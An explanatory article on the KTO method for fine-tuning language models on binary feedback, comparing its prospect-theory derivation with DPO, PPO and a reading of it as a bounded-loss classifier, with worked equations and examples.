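# Human-aware loss functions and the prospect-theory design of KTO

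## Prospect theory and training on human feedback

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a method for fine-tuning large language models on human feedback. It learns from single outputs labelled desirable or undesirable, whereas the best-known earlier methods need pairs of outputs and a judgement about which is better. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derived it from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. They also argued that the loss functions of several older methods, the quantities that training reduces, already contain a model of how people value outcomes, and they called such losses human-aware losses, or HALOs. A more deflationary reading is that KTO is a classifier with a bounded loss and the psychology is only an analogy. Judging between these readings requires comparing the formulas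 of prospect theory with those of the training methods.

### The value function and the weighting function

Expected utility theory, the standard economic model of risky choice, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, described choices that break this rule. For example, people give too little weight to merely probable outcomes when a certain outcome is also on offer. Kahneman and Tversky proposed an alternative in which people attach value to gains and losses rather than to their final wealth, and weight outcomes by something other than the stated probabilities.

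Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory and gave it the formulas that the machine-learning literature uses. Write $z_0$ for the reference point, the level above which an outcome counts as a gain and below which it counts as a loss, and $z$ for the outcome minus $z_0$. The value function is then

$$v(z)=\begin{cases} z^{\alpha} & \text{if } z\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-z)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z<0\end{cases}$$

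The reference point is often the status quo, but it can also be an expectation, so a $1,000 bonus can feel like a loss to someone who had counted on $1,500. The exponent α sets how much the value curve bends. With α = 0.88, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a gain of $200 a value of 105.9, so the second $100 adds less than the first. This makes people risk-averse about gains. It makes them risk-seeking about losses, because losing a second $100 hurts less than losing the first, and a gamble that might avoid the loss altogether looks attractive. The multiplier λ sets the strength of loss aversion. With λ = 2.25, losing $100 has a value of −129.5, more than twice the size of the value of gaining $100.

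Both numbers come from a small experiment. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, paid each a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions, and had them choose between a gamble shown on a computer screen and a series of sure amounts. The point at which a student switched from the gamble to the sure amount gave the gamble's cash equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curves separately for each student and reported the medians.

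A further set of questions tested loss aversion directly. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202. For a possible loss of $25 the required win was $61, and for $150 it was $280. Tversky and Kahneman took these answers to indicate a loss-aversion coefficient of about 2. Under the full theory, with all their fitted median parameters, the required win against a $100 loss is about $274, well above what the students asked for. The fitted coefficient of 2.25 is therefore better treated as a rough summary than as a fixed constant, and later researchers have re-estimated it.

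The other half of the theory concerns probability. For a gamble with a single gain, a person replaces the probability $p$ of that gain with

$$w^{+}(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where the median γ was 0.61. Losses have a function of the same form with a median parameter of 0.69. On these figures people treat a 5% chance of a gain as if it were 13%, and a 95% chance as if it were 79%. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky had already suggested that the overweighting of small probabilities may contribute to the appeal of both insurance and gambling.

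When a gamble has several possible gains, the 1992 version applies the weighting function to cumulative probabilities. In a gamble with a 60% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $100, the $100 outcome receives a weight of $w^{+}(0.2)$, which is 0.26 and higher than its probability of 0.2. The weight on winning at least $50 is $w^{+}(0.8)$, so the $50 outcome receives the remainder, $w^{+}(0.8)-w^{+}(0.2)$, which is 0.35 and well below its probability of 0.6.

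The two formulas together fit the students' answers fairly well, but not exactly. For a 5%, 75% and 95% chance of $100, the students' median cash equivalents were $14, $52 and $78, while the formulas give $10, $53 and $77. The curvature and the weighting together also imply that people avoid risk over likely gains and unlikely losses, and seek it over unlikely gains and likely losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

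### Two gambles

Ethayarajh and colleagues illustrate prospect theory with a gamble whose printed expected value does not match its payoffs. The gamble returns $100 with 80% probability and $60 with 20%, so its expected value is $92, but they give $80. They attribute a person's willingness to take a sure $60 instead to loss aversion. An expected value of $80 fits a simpler gamble, an 80% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, for which the theory makes a definite prediction.

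With curvature alone, an 80% chance of $100 has a value of $0.8\times 100^{0.88}$. A sure payment of $100\times 0.8^{1/0.88}$, or about $78, has the same value and is just below the gamble's expected value of $80. The weighting function then reduces the 80% chance to a weight of 0.607, which lowers the equivalent sure payment to about $57. This is close to the $60 in the KTO example, but loss aversion doesn't contribute to it because the gamble has no possible loss.

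Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, use a better example: an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. The gamble's expected value is $60, but they note that most people would accept far less than that to give it up. λ matters in this example because one outcome is a loss. With λ = 2.25 and no probability weighting, the gamble's value is $(0.8-0.2\times 2.25)\times 100^{0.88}$, which corresponds to a sure $30.

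The table lists these cash equivalents, which were all calculated from the 1992 medians, not observed in the experiment. Each column adds one component to the column on its left.

| Gamble | Expected value | Curvature | Loss aversion added | Probability weighting added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% win $100, 20% nothing | $80 | $78 | $78 | $57 |
| 80% win $100, 20% lose $100 | $60 | $56 | $30 | $2 |

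The $2 in the bottom corner is sensitive to small parameter changes because the weighted gain and the weighted loss almost cancel. Lowering λ from 2.25 to 2 raises it to about $7. The general pattern is less sensitive. When nothing can be lost, nearly all of the discount comes from how people weight probabilities.

Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out the weighting function, arguing that people do not see the full probability distribution of a language model's outputs. They keep the value function, which accounts for about a tenth of the discount in the gamble without losses and about half in the gamble with a possible loss. Liu and colleagues later brought the weighting function back into training.

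### The policy and its reference model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole output $y$ in response to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The probability it assigns to an output is written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the set of weights that training adjusts.

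Training on feedback usually comes after two other stages: pretraining on a great deal of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good examples. Engineers commonly keep a frozen copy of the supervised model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and compare the policy against it. The comparison for a single output is the implied reward:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

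The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If training has doubled the probability of an output, its implied reward is 0.69 nats; if training has halved it, the reward is −0.69, and if the probability is unchanged, the reward is zero. This reward is calculated from how far training has moved the policy towards or away from an output, not assigned by anyone. KTO uses it in place of the dollars in the gambles.

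Averaging the implied reward over the policy's own outputs gives the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), which measures how far the policy as a whole has moved:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose only two answers are possible, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and the policy now gives them 80% and 20%. Their implied rewards are 0.47 and −0.92 nats. The average reward over the policy's outputs is $0.8\times0.47-0.2\times0.92$, or about 0.19 nats. This average is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is never negative and is zero only when the two models agree. The divergence depends on which model's outputs are averaged over. Using the reference model's outputs instead, with the ratio inverted, gives 0.22 nats.

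### From preferences to DPO

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one, so the usual feedback is a prompt with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$. To turn comparisons into scores, engineers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has an underlying reward $r^*$, and the probability that a person prefers one answer depends on the difference:

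$$p^*(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a difference of one gives 73%, and a difference of two gives 88%. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers first train a separate reward model $r_\phi$ to fit the comparisons, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$. They then train the policy to maximise

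$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The objective rewards the policy for high-scoring answers and penalizes it for KL divergence from the reference model, with the coefficient β setting the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two practical reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

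This objective has an exact solution, on which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) rests. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Suppose the two earlier answers, which the reference model is equally likely to give, have rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy then gives the better answer 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1. A low β therefore lets the policy put almost all its probability on the highest-reward answer.

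The scaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, which makes the solution hard to use directly. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead, and obtained $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and the term cancels. What remains is a loss in which the policy itself stands in for the reward model:

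$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, r_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\, r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Training on it is ordinary classification that raises the implied reward of the preferred answer $y_w$ relative to that of the dispreferred answer $y_l$. Before the first step, the policy equals the reference model, so both implied rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to 0.626.

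Two properties of this loss are relevant to the dispute over KTO. First, each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(\beta r_\theta(x,y_l)-\beta r_\theta(x,y_w))$, which is close to 1 when $r_\theta$ is much higher for the dispreferred answer and close to 0 when it is much higher for the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Second, the loss depends only on the difference in $r_\theta$ between the two answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the dispreferred answer falls by a larger factor.

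In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than reinforcement learning did and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

### PPO-Clip

The reinforcement learning in that comparison was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual tool for the KL-penalised objective. Generating text means picking discrete tokens, and engineers cannot differentiate through the picks, so they sample outputs, score them, and make the tokens that did well more likely. The danger is that a model which takes several steps on the same batch of samples can move much too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a clipped objective against this. In the notation of language models, the policy maximises

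$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(q_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(q_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad q_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the samples, $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $y_t$, and the advantage $A_t$ is how much better that token turned out than the model's average choice at that point. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2.

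For a token with an advantage of +1, the objective grows with the token's probability until the probability reaches 1.2 times its old value. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. For a token with an advantage of −1, the objective becomes flat once the probability has fallen to 0.8 times its old value. Clipping does not remove the gradient when the probability moves in the wrong direction. If the token with an advantage of −1 has become 1.5 times as likely, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped −1.5, and the full gradient still acts to lower the token's probability.

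The 2026 text *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* describes clipping as a limit on the objective's incentive, with no hard bound on the ratio or on the KL divergence. Updates from other tokens can still push a probability past the threshold. Clipping still worked well in Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best of several KL penalties averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39.

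### Reference model and reference point

The reference model and the reference point are different baselines, despite their similar names. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible text. The reference point $z_0$ is a single number on the scale of implied reward. An output with an implied reward of 0.5 nats is more likely under the model being trained than under the reference model, whatever the value of $z_0$. It counts as a gain if $z_0$ is 0.2 and as a loss if $z_0$ is 0.8.

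Changing the reference model changes the implied reward of every output, while changing the reference point only shifts the boundary between gains and losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret DPO as taking its reference point from the dispreferred answer in each pair. In KTO, the reference point is, in principle, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, so an output counts as a gain only if training has raised its log-probability by more than the average increase for outputs the policy now generates.

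## How KTO is derived and what its loss does

Ethayarajh and colleagues derive KTO by replacing parts of the 1992 value function so that the result can be optimised with gradient descent. Like DPO, KTO starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by putting that solution into the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts a choice between two answers. KTO instead uses it in a model of how much a person values one answer, so it can learn from single labelled outputs.

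### The five substitutions

A chatbot's answer gives its reader no money, so the value function needs another input. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the implied reward $r_\theta$. They justify this with the equation behind DPO, in which β times the implied reward of the best policy equals the true reward, apart from the prompt-dependent term $\beta\log Z(x)$. Before training reaches that policy, the equality doesn't hold. At the first step every implied reward is zero, so only the labels distinguish an excellent answer from a useless one. After that, an answer's implied reward depends on how likely the model is to give it, whereas a $100 outcome in a gamble is the same amount whatever its probability.

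The second substitution concerns the reference point. DPO has a dispreferred answer to compare against, and KTO does not. In their first draft, Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed that people judge an output against all the prompts and outputs they have seen, which makes the reference point an expected reward under the policy. That version also needed the prompt-dependent term to average out to zero across prompts. The later version compares an output only with what the policy might say to the same prompt, and the term then cancels by itself:

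$$\big(\beta r_\theta(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\beta r_\theta(x,y')+\beta\log Z(x)\big]=\beta\big(r_\theta(x,y)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The reference point $z_0$ is therefore the KL divergence, and the margin is $z=r_\theta-z_0$. In practice, KTO uses a rough estimate of $z_0$ shared by all examples in a batch.

Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the power function in the value function with the logistic function σ, because the power function's exponent makes optimisation numerically unstable. With α = 0.88, the slope for gains is $0.88\,z^{-0.12}$, which grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero, and training begins at zero. The logistic function has a finite slope everywhere and, like the original, is concave for gains and convex for losses.

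But the logistic function bends much more than the original. Between a gain of 1 and a gain of 60, the slope of the power curve falls by about 39%, while the slope of the logistic curve, at the usual setting of β = 0.1, falls by 99%. The power curve also rises without limit, while σ stays between 0 and 1.

KTO replaces the exponent α with β, which sets how much the curve bends from inside the logistic function, as $\sigma(\beta z)$. A higher β makes the value level off sooner, which corresponds to a person who is more risk-averse about gains and more risk-seeking about losses. For example, an even chance of a margin of 0 or 40 nats averages 20 nats. With β = 0.1, this gamble has the same value as a sure 10.5 nats. With β = 0.01, it has the same value as a sure 19.8 nats, which corresponds to a person almost indifferent to risk. Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly use β = 0.1 because it came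 close to the best results in most of their settings, and they did not estimate it from people's choices.

Finally, KTO replaces the loss-aversion coefficient λ with two weights, $\lambda_D$ for desirable outputs and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. Both are 1 by default, and engineers can change them when one kind of example is scarce.

### The loss

Putting the pieces together gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big]$$

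$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights applies to the output. Training should maximise the value, so the loss subtracts it from $\lambda_y$, which also keeps the loss between 0 and $\lambda_y$. The two cases of the value function subtract the implied reward and the reference point in opposite orders, so raising the implied reward increases the value of a desirable output and reduces that of an undesirable one.

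With both weights at 1, every example starts with a loss of 0.5. Suppose that later in training, $z_0$ is 5 nats and an output has an implied reward of 25 nats, so its margin is 20 nats. At β = 0.1, its loss is 0.119 if the label is desirable and 0.881 if it is undesirable.

KTO's loss averages over a fixed dataset of labelled outputs. In prospect theory, a gamble's utility averages over the outcomes the gamble can produce, and the nearest equivalent here would be the outputs the policy can produce. The policy's own outputs enter KTO's loss only through $z_0$.

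### The gradient

The slope of $\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$. Treating $z_0$ as a constant, Ethayarajh and colleagues obtain

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[d(y)\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The last factor, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is the direction to adjust the model's parameters to make this output more likely. The sign $d(y)$ is −1 for a desirable output and +1 for an undesirable one. Training moves against the gradient, so it makes desirable outputs more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

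Everything else in the formula sets the size of the push. The weight $\lambda_y$ depends only on the label, and β is the same for all examples. The product $\sigma(\beta z)(1-\sigma(\beta z))$ depends on the margin, peaking at 0.25 when the margin is zero and falling off equally on both sides.

Supervised fine-tuning follows the same direction, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, but weights every output equally. KTO's update for a desirable output is thus a supervised update multiplied by a number that depends on the margin. If β is very low, this number hardly varies, so KTO on desirable outputs alone should behave much like supervised fine-tuning.

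An experiment by Ethayarajh and colleagues is consistent with this. They ran KTO on desirable outputs only, the same data that supervised fine-tuning would use, and averaged the scores on six benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning averaged 29.7, KTO with β = 0.01 averaged 29.6, and KTO with β = 0.1 averaged 31.1. Most of that increase came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where the three scores were 1.0, 1.5 and 12.5 respectively. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the similarity at low β to the looser tie to the reference model.

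### Saturation

The bounded curve matters most for outputs that the policy gets badly wrong. DPO instead applies $-\log\sigma$ to its margin. If KTO did the same for a desirable output, the loss would be $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$, and the factor in the gradient would be $1-\sigma(\beta z)$ instead of $\sigma(\beta z)(1-\sigma(\beta z))$. The table compares the two for a desirable output with a weight of 1 and β = 0.1. The figures were calculated from the formulas, not measured in a training run.

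| Margin (nats) | KTO loss | KTO gradient factor | Log-sigmoid loss | Log-sigmoid gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 6.00 | 0.998 |
| −40 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.02 | 0.982 |
| −20 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 2.13 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.13 | 0.119 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 60 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

At large positive margins the two losses are almost the same, because the policy already favours the output and neither loss pushes it much further. At large negative margins, KTO reduces a desirable output's influence while the log-sigmoid loss increases it. At −60 nats, the output has about 1% of its influence at the start of training under KTO, and roughly double under the log-sigmoid loss. The log-sigmoid gradient factor at that margin is about 400 times the KTO factor.

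For an undesirable output, the KTO gradient factors are the same but the losses are swapped. An undesirable output at +60 nats, which the policy now strongly favours, has a loss of 0.998 and a gradient factor of 0.0025. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the KTO update tends to zero as the implied reward tends to plus or minus infinity. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but KTO can also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn.

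A margin of −60 nats corresponds to a fall in an output's probability by a factor of about $10^{26}$. Because an output's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, an answer of 300 tokens reaches this margin with −0.2 nats per token, which makes each token about 18% less likely on average. An answer of 30 tokens would need −2 nats per token, which makes each token about 86% less likely. For a given reference point, long answers therefore reach the flat parts of the curve after much smaller changes to each token.

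### β and the learning rate

β appears twice in the gradient, once as a multiplier and once inside the logistic function, and the two have opposing effects. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the push on an output at a margin of zero from 0.025 to 0.0025. At a margin of 60 nats the same cut raises the push from 0.00025 to 0.0023, about nine times as much. The gradient factor falls to half its maximum at a margin of about 1.76/β, which is 18 nats for β = 0.1 and 176 nats for β = 0.01.

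With a low β, examples still contribute to the gradient at margins where a higher β would have made their contribution negligible. This lets the policy move further from the reference model, as in DPO.

The learning rate multiplies the whole update, so it determines how fast outputs move along the curve but not where the curve flattens. Adam and similar optimisers rescale gradients, so a multiplier common to all examples, such as the β at the front of the formula, has little effect. The β inside the logistic function matters more because it changes the relative weights of examples at different margins, which the rescaling preserves.

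Ethayarajh and colleagues generally used the same learning rate for KTO as for DPO. The *TRL documentation*, the manual for Hugging Face's library for training language models, strongly recommends a rate between $5\times10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$, with 8 to 32 examples per update. For small datasets it suggests smaller batches or more passes through the data rather than a higher rate. The saturation shown in the table may be one reason for caution. If one oversized step moves a desirable output to −60 nats, KTO has almost no gradient to bring it back, whereas a log-sigmoid loss would push it back harder than before.

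### A reference point without a gradient

Ethayarajh and colleagues explain why KTO works in terms of its reference point, the KL term. If the model raises the reward of a desirable output bluntly, the KL term also rises and the loss does not fall. To reduce the loss, the model has to learn what specifically makes the output desirable.

For example, suppose training makes the policy open every answer with the same friendly phrase. A desirable output containing the phrase gains 5 nats, but the policy's other outputs also gain 5 nats on average, so $z_0$ rises by 5. The margin stays at zero and the loss stays at 0.5. If the desirable output instead gains 5 nats while $z_0$ rises by only 1, the margin is 4 and the loss falls to 0.40.

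But this reasoning concerns the loss, while training follows the gradient, and no gradient flows through $z_0$. KTO computes $z_0$ at each step and treats it as a constant, so the update for the friendly answer is the same whether or not it will later raise $z_0$. Once $z_0$ has risen to match the answer's reward, the margin is back at zero, where the gradient factor is largest, and the next update raises the answer's probability at full strength again. Training does work against the phrase when it appears in undesirable outputs, because it makes those outputs less likely.

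The contrast between desirable and undesirable examples would make the learning selective with any fixed threshold. The reference point $z_0$ determines which examples are still near the steep part of the curve, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that its only function is to control saturation. Their intuition about blunt increases in reward explains why a falling loss is a sign of selective learning, but it doesn't show that $z_0$ makes the learning selective.

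KTO holds $z_0$ fixed because backpropagating through it made training much less stable. The formula suggests one possible cause. For a desirable output, the loss falls when $z_0$ falls, so the extra gradient would pull the policy back towards the reference model. For an undesirable output, the loss falls when $z_0$ rises, because the output then compares worse with the average. The extra gradient would then push the policy away from the reference model, regardless of the effect on its answers. In a balanced batch with similar margins, the two effects would roughly cancel, and any remainder would depend on the mix of labels in each batch.

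For undesirable outputs even the argument about the loss is weaker, because a KL divergence cannot be negative. Once $z_0$ is at zero, it cannot fall further as the probability of an undesirable output falls. A policy that lowers that probability by 20 nats, however crudely, reduces the loss on the output from 0.5 to 0.119. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that saturation is faster in this direction. This may also help explain why Hugging Face, which reports that some users have run KTO successfully on rejected outputs alone, recommends a conservative learning rate for doing so. Training on such data lowers the probability of bad answers without indicating which answers should become more likely.

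### What is left of prospect theory

| Part of the theory | Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Money | Implied reward, in nats |
| Reference point | Often the status quo, sometimes an expectation | Average implied reward of the policy's own outputs |
| Curve | Power function, without limit | Logistic function, between 0 and 1 |
| Curvature | α, median 0.88 | β, usually 0.1 |
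| Loss aversion | λ on outcomes below the reference point, median 2.25 | $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ on the two labels, both 1 by default |
| Probability weighting | Separate functions for gains and losses | None |

KTO keeps prospect theory's idea of a reference point and an S-shaped curve that is steepest at that point, but it doesn't use the 1992 parameter estimates.

Loss aversion is the part of the 1992 function that KTO changes most. In that function, λ applies to outcomes below the reference point. KTO assigns weights by label, so a desirable output has the same weight whether its margin is positive or negative. At the default settings, a desirable output that rises 10 nats above the reference point gains 0.23 in value, and one that falls 10 nats below it loses 0.23. Changing $\lambda_D$ scales both sides of the curve equally, so no choice of weights can make the fall count for more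 than the rise. In their first draft, Ethayarajh and colleagues say that desirable and undesirable outputs correspond to gains and losses in the psychologists' sense. On that reading, an output is classed as a gain or a loss both by its label and by the sign of its margin, and the two can disagree.

Ethayarajh and colleagues dropped probability weighting because people don't see the probabilities. Someone reading a chatbot's answer isn't told, for example, that it had a 5% chance of appearing. But the 1992 theory also covers bets on events with no stated probabilities, where people rely on their own sense of how likely things are. Readers may well have such a sense about a chatbot they use often, so the argument is more a reason to simplify the model than proof that probability weighting is irrelevant.

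They are more cautious about the value function they keep, and say that a curve for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people perceive text quality. They leave open which curve and reference point would best describe that perception, and how much both vary between people and between kinds of text. The abstract of the conference version, *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024), adds that no single human-aware loss is best in every setting.

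## The rival account: KTO as a classifier with a bounded loss

Someone who had never heard of Kahneman and Tversky could have arrived at KTO's loss by treating feedback as a classification problem. The data are outputs with a label, desirable or undesirable, and the task is to predict the label. Logistic regression, the textbook method for this, gives each example a score, subtracts an offset, and turns the result into a probability with the logistic function. KTO performs the same operations. With the implied reward as the score, the predicted probability that an output is desirable is

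$$p(x,y)=\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big)$$

With both weights at 1, KTO's loss is $1-p$ for a desirable output and $p$ for an undesirable one. Each is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label, so the average loss is an error rate. Statisticians more often use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right label and has no upper limit.

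| Part of KTO | Prospect-theory reading | Classifier reading |
|---|---|---|
| Margin $r_\theta-z_0$ | Gain or loss | Score after subtracting the offset |
| Reference point $z_0$ | Boundary between gains and losses | Offset, or decision threshold |
| β | Risk aversion | Inverse of a temperature |
| $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ | Loss aversion | Class weights |
| Logistic value | Felt value of an output | Probability given to the right label |

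A classifier's temperature divides its scores before they enter the logistic function. β is the inverse of the temperature, so β = 0.1 corresponds to a temperature of 10 nats. As β rises, the probabilities move towards 0 and 1, and the loss comes closer to a plain count of mistakes. Setting $\lambda_D$ to 10 has the same effect on the loss as including every desirable output ten times.

The score also has a meaning that doesn't depend on psychology. With β = 1 and $z_0=0$, $p$ equals $\pi_\theta/(\pi_\theta+\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the probability that the policy generated the output, assuming the policy and the reference model were equally likely to be its source. Training raises this probability for desirable outputs and lowers it for undesirable ones.

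Three papers develop parts of this account. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, train a classifier with cross-entropy on the same kind of data as KTO. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, describe both that method and KTO as binary classification and connect their losses to distances between probability distributions. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, treat training on binary labels as minimising a classifier's expected loss. None of them claims that the psychology is only an analogy, which is an inference from their results. Jung and colleagues present their theory as a complement to the KTO paper.

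### The link to total variation distance

Suppose half the examples are desirable and both weights are 1. Write $\mathbb{E}_+$ for an average over desirable examples and $\mathbb{E}_-$ for an average over undesirable ones. KTO's loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_+[1-p]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_-[p]=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_+[p]-\mathbb{E}_-[p]\big)$$

Training therefore tries to widen the gap between the mean of $p$ on desirable outputs and its mean on undesirable ones. The overlap between the two sets limits how wide the gap can be. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the probabilities of an example in the two sets. Because $p$ lies between 0 and 1,

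$$\mathbb{E}_+[p]-\mathbb{E}_-[p]=\sum p\,(P_+-P_-)\;\le\sum_{P_+>P_-}(P_+-P_-)=\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. KTO's loss therefore cannot fall below $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on these data.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. They make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the desirable outputs and 20%, 30% and 50% of the undesirable ones. The total variation distance is 0.4, so KTO's loss starts at 0.5 and cannot fall below 0.3. To approach 0.3, the classifier has to move $p$ towards 1 for A, where most labels are desirable, and towards 0 for C, where most are undesirable. The value of $p$ for B does not affect the loss. Cross-entropy is lowest when $p$ matches the share of desirable labels for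 each answer, which is 75% for A, 50% for B and 17% for C.

Haldar and colleagues prove the total variation result for KTO. They add the losses of the two classes instead of averaging them, so their minimum is $1-\mathrm{TV}$. They obtain a minimum of $\log 4-2\,\mathrm{JS}$ for BCO, the cross-entropy method of Jung and colleagues. Here JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a smoother measure of the difference between two distributions.

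Haldar and colleagues also derive the ideal policy for each loss. It multiplies the reference model's probability for an output by a function of $R$, the ratio of the output's probability among desirable examples to its probability among undesirable ones. For KTO, this is a step function, infinite when $R$ is above 1 and zero when it is below. For BCO, it is $R^{1/\beta}$, which they expect to capture subtler differences because it is smoother. How much smoother depends on β. If the reference model gives outputs A, B and C equal probability, BCO's ideal policy at β = 1 gives them 71%, 24% and 5%. At the usual β = 0.1, it gives A more than 99.99%, so the two ideal policies are almost the same in this example.

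These minima assume that the classifier can give any output any score, but a policy's scores are limited because its probabilities must add up to one. In the example, the policy can make A at most three times as likely as the reference model does, so A's implied reward cannot exceed 1.1 nats. With β = 0.1 and $z_0=0$, $p$ for A then stays below 0.53, and the loss cannot fall below 0.39. The lower bound of 0.3 still holds, but no policy can reach it with those settings.

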